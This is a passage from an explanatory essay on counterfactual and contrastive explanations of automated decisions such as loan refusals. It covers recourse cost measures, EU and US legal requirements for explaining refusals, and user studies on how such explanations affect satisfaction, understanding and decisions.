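where κ(x′) is the class that the model assigns to x′. The set A(x) can keep some features fixed, such as place of birth, and let others move in only one direction, such as age. If no form in A(x) leads to class d, the person has no recourse, even though contrastive reasons exist. The real outcome does not appear in the formula at all.

The change the program recommends depends on the cost function. Dana could pay off $6,000 of her debt or find a guarantor. Suppose applicants' debts range from nothing to $100,000, Dana can repay $500 a month, and her sister would need a month to arrange a guarantee.

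| How the program measures cost | Pay off $6,000 | Find a guarantor | Cheaper option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features changed | 1 | 1 | Neither |
| Share of the feature's range | 0.06 | 1 | Pay off debt |
| Months needed | 12 | 1 | Find a guarantor |

The bank doesn't know about her budget or her sister, so it would probably use one of the first two measures. Measuring change as a share of each feature's range treats finding a guarantor as equivalent to paying off $100,000. Using the same measure for every applicant also assumes that a change is equally hard for all of them, but $6,000 is a much bigger obstacle for some people than for others.

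One remedy is to show people several options. This makes the explanation longer, but Dana can judge for herself which is easiest.

### Features that change together

The formula also assumes that people can change each feature separately. Suppose Dana moves to a better-paid job to clear her debt faster. Six months later she owes less than $20,000, but the tree now rejects her application because she has not held the new job for a year. The bank was right that she would get the loan if she lowered her debt and everything else stayed the same, but she lowered it by changing jobs, which also reset her time in the job.

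A better formulation searches over actions instead of feature values. If F(x, a) is the person's form after action a has had all its effects, the program minimises the cost of a, subject to κ(F(x, a)) = d. This would warn Dana about changing jobs. But it needs a causal model of how jobs, incomes and debts affect one another. The classifier does not contain such a model, and the bank could easily get one wrong.

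Links between features can also make changes easier. Luis needs three changes, but he will pass the employment test if he stays in his job for eight more months. A pay rise from $22,000 to $30,000 would get him past the income test and help him pay off his debt. The number of features in an explanation is therefore a poor measure of how much effort the changes would take.

### Advice that goes out of date

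Dana needs a year to pay off $6,000 at $500 a month. If the bank retrains its model during that year and lowers the debt limit to $15,000, it will refuse her again, and she will need another ten months.

The bank could guard against this by recommending changes that would also satisfy plausible future models. Dana would then aim for $15,000 from the start, which would take 22 months instead of 12. If the limit never changed, she would have waited ten months longer than necessary. Alternatively, the bank could promise to apply the old limit to anyone who meets it within a year. That would put the risk on the bank, which controls when the model changes.

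The advice can make a model out of date. If the bank tells thousands of applicants to find guarantors, some will sign up relatives who couldn't repay the loan. A guarantor would then be a weaker sign that the bank will get its money back, and the bank would have a reason to retrain the model.

### What people find satisfying

*Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (Domnich, Veski and colleagues, 2025) examines whether people value actionability more than simplicity. It uses CounterEval, a dataset in which 206 people rated 30 counterfactual explanations. In one, a 31-year-old woman with a high-school education works 20 hours a week and has a below-average salary. To earn an above-average salary, she must get a bachelor's degree, which changes one feature but could take years.

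Participants rated each explanation on overall satisfaction and seven more specific qualities. Feasibility meant that the suggested changes were realistic and actionable, and trust meant believing that they would bring about the desired outcome. Most ratings ran from 1 to 6, but complexity ran from −2 (too simple) to 2 (too complex), with 0 as the ideal.

Domnich and colleagues excluded ten people, mostly for signs of careless answers, and then used regression to estimate how satisfaction changed with each quality when the other qualities stayed the same.

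| Quality | Change in satisfaction per extra point |
|---|---|
| Trust | 0.362 |
| Feasibility | 0.358 |
| Completeness | 0.170 |
| Complexity | 0.080 |
| Consistency | 0.067 |
| Fairness | 0.017 (not significant) |
| Understandability | −0.069 |

Feasibility and trust were the strongest predictors of satisfaction, and their effects were nearly equal. Moving from the lowest to the highest rating raised predicted satisfaction by about 1.8 points for feasibility, compared with 0.3 for complexity, which ranked fourth. All seven qualities together explained about 76% of the variation in satisfaction. Without feasibility and trust, the other five explained 58%.

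The analysis probably understates the importance of complexity. A straight-line regression assumes that satisfaction keeps rising or falling from "too simple" to "too complex", but the ideal was in the middle, at 0. High satisfaction clustered near 0, and low satisfaction was more common at both extremes. A fairer test would have measured how far each rating was from the ideal. The small positive coefficient suggests only that people disliked overly simple explanations slightly more than overly complex ones.

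The results also do not show that making an explanation more feasible would make people more satisfied with it. The same people gave all the ratings, and someone who liked an explanation may have scored it highly on everything. Ratings of five of the qualities, including feasibility and trust, tended to be correlated. The participants were judging advice for imaginary people, so they never had to follow it. Still, the study is reasonable evidence that people do not judge counterfactual explanations mainly by how simple they are.

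### The European right to an explanation

In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found her credit inadequate. Yet the information Dun & Bradstreet gave her suggested that her credit was very good. An expert appointed by an Austrian court thought she should receive the mathematical formula, her value for each factor and the ranges of data that received the same value. To let her check this information, the expert also wanted her to have a year's worth of scores calculated by the same rule.

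The Court of Justice of the European Union set a different standard for explanations in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). It held that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough.

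The Court objected that such descriptions were not concise or intelligible enough. This counts against reading someone a 40-test path, but it less clearly rules out a path as short as Dana's.

The Court added that the Austrian court could find it sufficient to tell the customer the extent to which different personal data would have led to a different result. This is close to a counterfactual explanation, but the Court accepted this approach without requiring it. It also held that people must be able to understand which of their personal data the system used. Dana could not tell from "You have no guarantor" that the bank had used her income, so a single contrastive reason may be too short.

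This right exists mainly to let people express their view of an automated decision and contest it. Alice's gender would therefore be a highly relevant reason, although she cannot act on it to get the loan. At least some applicants could act on advice to buy a home, but it would not help Alice contest the decision.

The right covers decisions made solely by automated means that have legal or similarly significant effects. A company that claims a trade secret must still show the protected information to a court or regulator, which decides how much the person may see. No one can appeal the Court's interpretation, so changing it would take a later ruling or an amendment to the GDPR.

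### How many reasons a US lender must give

In the United States, Regulation B requires lenders to explain refusals. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency in charge of it, publishes the rule in *§ 1002.9 Notifications*. Lenders must give specific reasons, including the principal ones. A lender cannot just say that an applicant failed to meet its internal standards or scored too low.

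The rule sets no maximum number of reasons. The CFPB's official interpretation, *Comment for 1002.9*, advises that giving more than four is unlikely to help the applicant, but it also prohibits leaving out any principal reason. It cites no evidence for the number four.

A lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against an applicant. It can write "length of residence" without adding that the applicant had not lived at their address long enough. A reason this short does not tell the applicant what to aim for.

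The interpretation allows lenders that use a points system to choose the reasons in several ways, such as comparing the applicant with people who only just passed or with everyone who applied. Here is an invented example with a pass mark of 100.

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of residence | 10 | 25 | 15 |
| Debt | 30 | 40 | 45 |
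| Payment record | 45 | 40 | 40 |
| Total | 85 | 105 | 100 |

The applicant falls furthest behind on length of residence when compared with people who just passed, and on debt when compared with all applicants. Both methods are contrastive in the everyday sense, but they don't find a contrastive reason in the logical sense because they don't check which changes would lead to an approval. For example, matching the average debt score of those who just passed would bring the applicant's total only to 95.

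The reasons must also describe factors the lender actually considered. Luis's path through the loan tree tests only his income and ends in refusal, so his notice would give his income as the reason. If he then raised his income and reapplied at once, his new path would end in refusal because of his short time in the job. He could have learned this from a contrastive reason, but it would include features that were not used in the original refusal. The lender could add the warning as advice, separate from its reasons.

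An inaccurate reason can also lead someone to change the wrong thing. In ABA Banking Journal's *Compliance question of the month* (2026), a bank asks how to explain its refusal of a mortgage to a non-permanent resident with a good credit score and enough income. The bank doubted that the income would continue. The journal advises against giving "insufficient income" as the reason, because it would be inaccurate, and suggests saying that the bank could not determine whether the income was stable. An applicant who believed the first reason might try to earn more, which would not address the bank's doubt.

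### The US rules in 2026

Lenders must still give specific reasons, but the CFPB has withdrawn some of its guidance on how that duty applies to AI. An earlier CFPB announcement explained that lenders must give specific reasons even when a complex algorithm makes them hard to identify. The agency withdrew its circulars on complex algorithms and sample forms in May 2025 (CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*).

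The CFPB amended Regulation B in April 2026. The final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), leaves the section on notices unchanged but limits what applicants can do with the reasons they receive. A neutral criterion that puts one group at a disadvantage is now unlawful only if the lender intends it as a proxy for a protected characteristic. Alice would still have a case, because the classifier uses gender directly. If it used a neutral feature that was more common among men, she would have to show intent.

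A second rule in May, which the agency summarises in *12 CFR Part 1002*, removed reasons for refusal from the data that lenders must report about small-business loans. This makes it harder for outsiders to study those reasons, but it does not affect the notices that applicants receive.

From January 2027, banks in Colorado will have to show customers all the data that AI used to refuse them a loan and give them a way to correct mistakes, according to *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026). A full list of data can reveal errors that a short reason would miss, although the list is not contrastive. Features that an applicant cannot change, such as age, can also be worth mentioning because she can still correct a wrong date of birth.

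## What happens when people use these explanations

People can like an explanation without learning from it, and they can learn from it without making better decisions. Experiments on contrastive explanations have measured all three outcomes, though seldom in the same people. The results are not fully consistent, and they depend heavily on what the researchers compared the contrastive explanations with.

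### Plain paths against contrastive text

In the first of two experiments on decision trees, Maruf and colleagues compared a plain path explanation with one that added a contrast. Forty-one people played the director of a childcare centre whose AI system gives each applicant priority, a place on the waiting list or a rejection. Another 42 played a sales representative at a telecoms company whose system predicts which customers will leave. Participants read a profile and figures showing how common each outcome was among people with the same features. They guessed the outcome, saw the tree's prediction and then read the two explanations side by side.

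One child got priority despite already having good childcare. A plain explanation gives only the decision path, which shows that children with this child's features are almost certain to get priority. The contrastive explanation began with the fact that children with good childcare are far more likely to join the waiting list (54%) than to get priority (11%), which might lead someone to expect the waiting list. It then gave the path to show that the AI had learned something different about children who also have average health and parents in challenging employment.

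This text contrasts the prediction with a reasonable expectation, but it isn't a contrastive reason because it doesn't identify a change that would put the child on the waiting list.

| Setting | Preferred contrastive | Preferred plain path | Liked both | Liked neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Childcare | 112 | 45 | 13 | 35 |
| Telecoms | 117 | 78 | 11 | 46 |

Each participant compared five or six pairs, so these are counts of judgements rather than participants. Of the judgements that favoured one version, 71% favoured the contrastive one for childcare and 60% for telecoms. The team's statistical test treated every judgement as if it came from a different person, so the result is somewhat less certain than the reported significance suggests.

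The contrastive explanations included the decision path and averaged 60 words, against 29 for the plain ones, so the experiment doesn't support the idea that shorter explanations are better. People didn't seem to prefer the contrastive version just because it was longer, since their preference depended on the type of contrast. When it explained why the tree had not predicted a class that looked more likely, people clearly favoured it (33 to 13 for childcare and 23 to 6 for telecoms). When the tree made the expected prediction and the extra text was only about a feature that had turned out not to matter, people had no clear preference (8 to 6 in favour of the contrastive version for childcare and 20 to 14 against it for telecoms).

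### Contrast helps most after a surprise

Participants also rated, from 1 to 5, how well each explanation helped them understand the AI's reasoning. In the childcare group, the contrastive versions averaged 3.61 whether or not participants had guessed the prediction correctly. Plain paths averaged 3.20 when participants had guessed correctly and 2.66 when they had not. In the telecoms group, people preferred the contrastive version only when the prediction differed from what they expected.

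Childcare participants who had guessed the prediction found more irrelevant, misleading or contradictory material in the contrastive version than in the plain one, while those who had not guessed it saw no difference. This is what the philosophical account of contrast would lead us to expect. People who guessed wrong already have a foil in mind, the outcome they expected instead, and the plain path does not address it. The extra text can get in the way for people who guessed right, since they have no foil to rule out.

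A bank can reasonably guess, without asking, that loan applicants expect approval, since few people apply for a loan they think they won't get. A clinic that sends thousands of people a "low risk" result cannot assume that the result surprised them, so a plain explanation may work better.

All these scores come from people judging their own understanding. Nobody had to predict what the tree would do with another child.

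### What people ask next

The second experiment used the team's tree for predicting heart disease. Each of 89 people played three patients. For each patient, they read a path explanation and received the goal of understanding the prediction, changing it from high risk or keeping it at low risk. They then chose at least three of six follow-up questions and rated the answers. The questions ranked as follows for each goal, with 1 as the most popular.

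| Question | To understand | To change | To keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which changes would give the other prediction? | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Why not the other prediction? | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| What if one factor changed? | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Which changes would leave the prediction the same? | 6 | 6 | 1 |
| Which factors does the AI use? | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Which factors does it not use? | 2 | 5 | 5 |

People wanted to know what would change the prediction even when their only goal was to understand it. They were less interested in "Why not the other prediction?", although this is closer to the question that Lipton and Lewis wrote about. Since both questions are contrastive but only the first is about options, the ranking is better evidence that people want to know their options than that they want contrast for its own sake.

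People did not always rate the popular answers as more useful than the path. Those who wanted to change the prediction rated the answer about changes 6.27 out of 7 for usefulness on average, compared with 5.12 for the path. Those who wanted to understand the prediction rated the path they had already read about as useful as the answer. The averages were 6.05 for the answer and 5.90 for the path, and the difference was not significant.

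Each goal always came with the same patient, so differences between the patients may have affected the results. The predictions were also easy to guess. Only 13% differed from what the participant expected, too few for the team to check whether contrastive explanations again helped more when a prediction was unexpected.

Letting people experiment with a model may work better than giving them a fixed explanation. Maruf and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Cheng and colleagues in which some participants could change the features and see how the prediction changed. These participants understood the model better than those who saw a static display, both by their own account and on the researchers' tests.

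### Preferences vary with the person and the situation

A bare path is a weak competitor. For *Human-centered explanation does not fit all*, researchers set contrastive explanations against a full account of the reasons. They surveyed 698 people in the United States in 2022. Each participant read about one AI decision and ranked six explanations of it. For a refused loan, the six were:

- a complete account of the applicant's circumstances, good and bad
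- a counterfactual giving the job and income that would have led to an approval
- a contrast with another customer who got a loan
- a contrast with the applicant's own successful application two years earlier
- a detailed comparison with a similar customer who also failed to get a loan
- a brief comparison with such a customer

Across all scenarios, the complete account ranked highest for detail, understandability, trust, usefulness and overall preference. The brief comparison with a similar case ranked lowest on all five measures. People found it harder to pick out the important information in the complete account, but still thought it helped them most to understand the decision.

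The refused loan was an exception because people most liked the counterfactual and the contrast with a successful customer. Both explanations gave unemployment and lack of income as the reason, and many participants wrote that these were the facts that mattered. The complete account also mentioned that the applicant was a single woman, and a few participants objected to demographic details. Its lower ranking may therefore have been due as much to its content as to its length.

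Under time pressure, people rated some kinds of contrastive explanation about as highly as the complete explanation. These included a contrast with the driver's usual journey when a driving app predicted a late arrival, and a contrast with a healthier user when a medical program warned of heart trouble.

Participants also disagreed about whom the explanation should compare them with. In their comments, 14 people disliked comparisons with others and 13 disliked comparisons of any kind, while 17 liked comparisons with someone typical or similar. These are small numbers, but the comments show that a contrastive explanation can put people off in a way that a list of reasons does not. Dana, for example, might resent being compared with her neighbour even if the bank's comparison is accurate.

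Every contrastive explanation in the survey was also short, so the rankings don't show whether participants disliked contrast or wanted more detail. Participants also didn't have to use the explanations for anything.

A smaller study, *From Facts to Foils* (Trapp, Sadeghi and Vogelsang, 2025), compared two kinds of explanation for smart homes, where rules switch devices on and off. Suppose Alice finds a lamp on that she expected to be off. A causal explanation describes how the system's rules turned it on. A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change that would have kept it off, leaving out things she cannot control, such as the weather. The 17 participants preferred causal explanations when time was short and because their language was simpler, but preferred counterfactual ones when they wanted to fix a problem.

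The sample is tiny, but the pattern matches the heart disease experiment, where the answer about changes stood out only for people who wanted a different prediction. The difference in language is also easy to believe, because the counterfactuals followed a template that is hard to work through on the spot: a device would be in the expected state if some things had happened and others had not.

### Knowing the reason but not the rule

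van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating XAI*, tested people's understanding as well as asking about it. Their participants imagined having type 1 diabetes and using a system that recommends more or less insulin than usual before a meal.

In the first experiment, 45 people in three groups saw 18 situations, each with the system's advice. One group also received a contrastive rule, which gave the deciding factor and the threshold at which the advice would have changed. Another received two similar past situations in which different doses had proved correct. The third group received no explanation. Everyone then saw 30 new situations without advice or explanations, predicted what the system would recommend, and picked which of three factors would decide it.

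People who saw the rules were significantly better than both other groups at picking the deciding factor, but not at predicting the advice. The examples did not significantly improve performance on either task.

People could identify the reason for a piece of advice without being any better at predicting the advice. The system used six factors, and most had a numerical threshold, such as 17 minutes of planned exercise or a temperature of 26°C. Someone who remembers that temperature mattered last time still has to remember the threshold. Each rule covered only the factor that decided one case, and participants had to work out the rest. Most of those who got explanations said they found them hard to apply to new situations, and several wanted to know why the system had a particular rule.

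The system may also have been too intuitive for explanations to add much. People without explanations already picked the right factor nearly 70% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from guessing. With about 15 people in each group, the experiment could detect only large differences.

The group with rules felt they understood the system better than the group without explanations did. Across all participants, however, this feeling was unrelated to how well they predicted the advice (correlation −0.007).

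The experiment had no group with non-contrastive rules, so it cannot show whether the contrast helped people find the deciding factor. Van der Waa and colleagues cite an earlier comparison by Lim and colleagues, in which rules explaining why a system acted as it did helped people understand its behaviour more than rules explaining why it did not act differently. That result fits Dana's case, where the supportive reason determines the outcome for more applicants than the contrastive one does.

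### Reading too much into an explanation

The bank's decision tree tests income first, and it would have approved Dana with either a guarantor or less debt. If the bank tells her that it would have approved her with a guarantor, she may conclude that the tree relies on guarantors more than on anything else, which the explanation doesn't show.

Xuan, Small and colleagues, in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, tested 200 people for this kind of mistake. They used two simple models, a decision tree and a logistic regression, which adds up weighted features. They explained each model in four ways:

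- a description of its structure
- a picture of the boundary between its classes
- scores for the importance of each feature
- counterfactuals

For each explanation, participants judged one statement about something it contained and another about something it left open.

The importance scores and the pictures were the easiest to understand, but people also overinterpreted them the most. Counterfactuals and descriptions of the model's structure were harder to understand but less misleading. People who overinterpreted an explanation were also more confident than those who recognised its limits.

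This result counts against the idea that contrastive reasons, which name a change, are the easiest explanations to grasp, at least compared with a set of importance scores. But a counterfactual makes a narrow claim, which may leave less room for mistakes. People who struggled with the counterfactuals may also have been less inclined to draw conclusions from them, in which case a lower number of mistakes would be weaker evidence in favor of counterfactuals.

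All the explanations were true of the models, so making them more faithful would not have prevented these mistakes. The remedies that Xuan and colleagues discuss all make the explanation longer. They suggest stating an explanation's limits or adding a second kind of explanation, and they cite a study by Bove and colleagues in which giving people several counterfactuals improved both their tested understanding and their satisfaction. Dana, for example, would be less likely to think everything depended on a guarantor if the bank also told her about the debt.

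### Following bad advice

Van der Waa and colleagues' second experiment tested whether explanations improve decisions. Another 45 people used a system that gave advice on insulin doses and was right two-thirds of the time. In a practice round, they learned after each decision whether they had chosen the correct dose. They then made 30 decisions with the system's advice and, in two of the three groups, an explanation.

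Both groups that saw explanations followed the advice more often than the group that saw none, but neither made significantly more correct decisions. The evidence for this increase is weaker for the rules than for the examples, because the result for the rules was barely significant (p = 0.049) and came after the researchers excluded one person who followed the advice only a third of the time.

An explanation can accurately describe how a system decides and still mislead people when the system is wrong. The correct insulin dose depended on whether the patient planned more than 17 minutes of exercise, but the system used a threshold of 20. It made similar mistakes about temperature and stress. A rule that quotes the 20-minute threshold describes the system correctly but gives the wrong threshold for choosing a dose. Participants had to remember from practice where the advice had failed to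 catch the mistake, because the rule contained nothing that would reveal it.

### Learning to decide without help

The largest experiment on decisions supports contrastive explanations, but only for one outcome. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* reports on 628 people who chose which of seven exercises was best for each of a series of fictional characters. The AI suggests Pilates for one character, Natalie, who is 62, does little exercise, likes indoor and group activities, and wants to build muscle and become more flexible.

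An ordinary explanation gave all the reasons for choosing Pilates: it suits Natalie's fitness, goals and preferences. The contrastive explanation began with resistance training, which many people would choose. According to this explanation, resistance training might build more muscle, but Pilates would do more for her flexibility.

The researchers generated the contrast in four steps:

1. A model trained on an expert's choices scores each exercise by how well it fits the person's fitness, goals and preferences. The AI suggests the one with the highest score.
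2. A second model, trained on the choices of people without expertise, predicts the exercise that most people would pick instead. This is the foil.
3. For each aspect, the program subtracts the foil's score from the score of the AI's suggestion, using the expert's weights. Aspects on which the two exercises score the same drop out, as in the comparison of the albatross with the fulmar.
4. A language model turns the remaining differences into prose.

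Participants answered five questions without help, then 14 with whatever support their group received, then five more without help. The researchers made the AI's suggestion wrong on four of the 14. Two further groups saw contrasts with other foils, one with a random exercise and the other with the participant's own answer, which they had to give before seeing the AI's suggestion.

| Support | Followed the AI when it was wrong | Correct afterwards, without help |
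|---|---|---|
| None | – | 32% |
| All the reasons | 58% | 39% |
| Contrast with a likely choice | 58% | 47% |
| Contrast with a random choice | 54% | 41% |
| Contrast with the person's own choice | 59% | 43% |

Only the explanation that drew a contrast with a likely choice taught people significantly more than the list of reasons did. The gain was eight percentage points, or less than half a question out of five. The researchers tested people straight after the task, so they could not tell whether the gain would last.

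In the printed example, both explanations are about 70 words long, so shorter length does not explain the gain. The contrastive explanation covers one aspect of the choice, compared with three in the other, so it has more room to explain that aspect.

The choice of foil may matter more than the presence of a contrast. People given a random foil were only two points ahead of those who read the full list of reasons, while people given a likely foil were eight points ahead. The difference between the two foils was only marginally significant (p = 0.09), so this reading is plausible but not established. Even the random foils were reasonable exercises, and a random medical treatment would be a much worse comparison.

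Using a person's own answer as the foil worked no better than using a predicted one, even though the system no longer had to guess what the person thought. People in this group saw a contrast only when they disagreed with the AI. Otherwise, they saw a list of reasons for the answer they had already given. They also felt less competent and less free than people who saw a contrast before deciding. Being told repeatedly why they were wrong was probably unpleasant.

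In the three groups the researchers compared for accuracy, people with AI support were right 56% to 58% of the time. Accuracy did not differ significantly between contrastive explanations and the list of reasons. None of the contrastive versions made people significantly better at resisting wrong suggestions. When the AI was wrong, people with support were right 14% of the time, compared with 29% for people without it.

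Contrastive explanations had little chance to help in this design, because whenever the AI's suggestion was wrong, the foil was wrong too, and usually worse. The researchers cite a fact-checking study in which people who saw evidence both for and against a claim relied less on a language model's mistakes. In that task, one side was always right.

People who scored high on a questionnaire about open-mindedness, the willingness to weigh other views and new evidence, learned more from the contrast with a likely choice than people who scored low. They got 52% right afterwards, compared with 42%. How much people learned was unrelated to how competent they felt.

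The comparisons with the group that had no AI are slightly unfair because the researchers removed people who scored below 20% with AI support, but not those who scored below 20% without it. This does not affect the comparison between contrastive explanations and the list of reasons.

### Why the results disagree

Some of the conflict comes from what the explanations were compared with. Contrastive explanations did well against a bare decision path, but in the 2022 survey they did not do well against a complete account of the reasons. The insulin experiments compared explanations with no explanation, so any benefit or harm might have come from having an explanation of some kind. In the exercise experiment, every group that saw the AI's suggestions also saw an explanation, so the results cannot show whether explanations made people follow bad advice more often.

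The choice of foil explains some of the remaining differences in results. Contrast helped most when the foil was something the person was likely to have in mind, such as an expected place on the waiting list or a popular but inferior exercise. It helped little when the foil was random or the prediction was unsurprising. Winikoff's pancake robot fits this pattern, since its audience probably never thought of tossing the pancake. Where a profession has a standard practice, that may be a good foil. The exercise researchers cite a study in which doctors said they would like an AI system to compare its suggestions with existing standards of care.

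People could also learn different things from the tasks. The contrast between Pilates and resistance training teaches them something about exercise that they can use for the next person, while a threshold in an insulin system is a fact about that system that they have to memorise. The exercise test measured how often people agreed with an expert, so it does not show that contrast helped anyone understand the AI. Its results are encouraging for a trainee loan officer who will see hundreds of applications, but much less relevant to Dana, who wants to know what to do about a single application.

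Finally, the researchers measured different things, and different measures can give conflicting results even within one experiment. In van der Waa and colleagues' experiment, people who saw the rules said they understood the insulin system better, but they were no better at predicting its advice.
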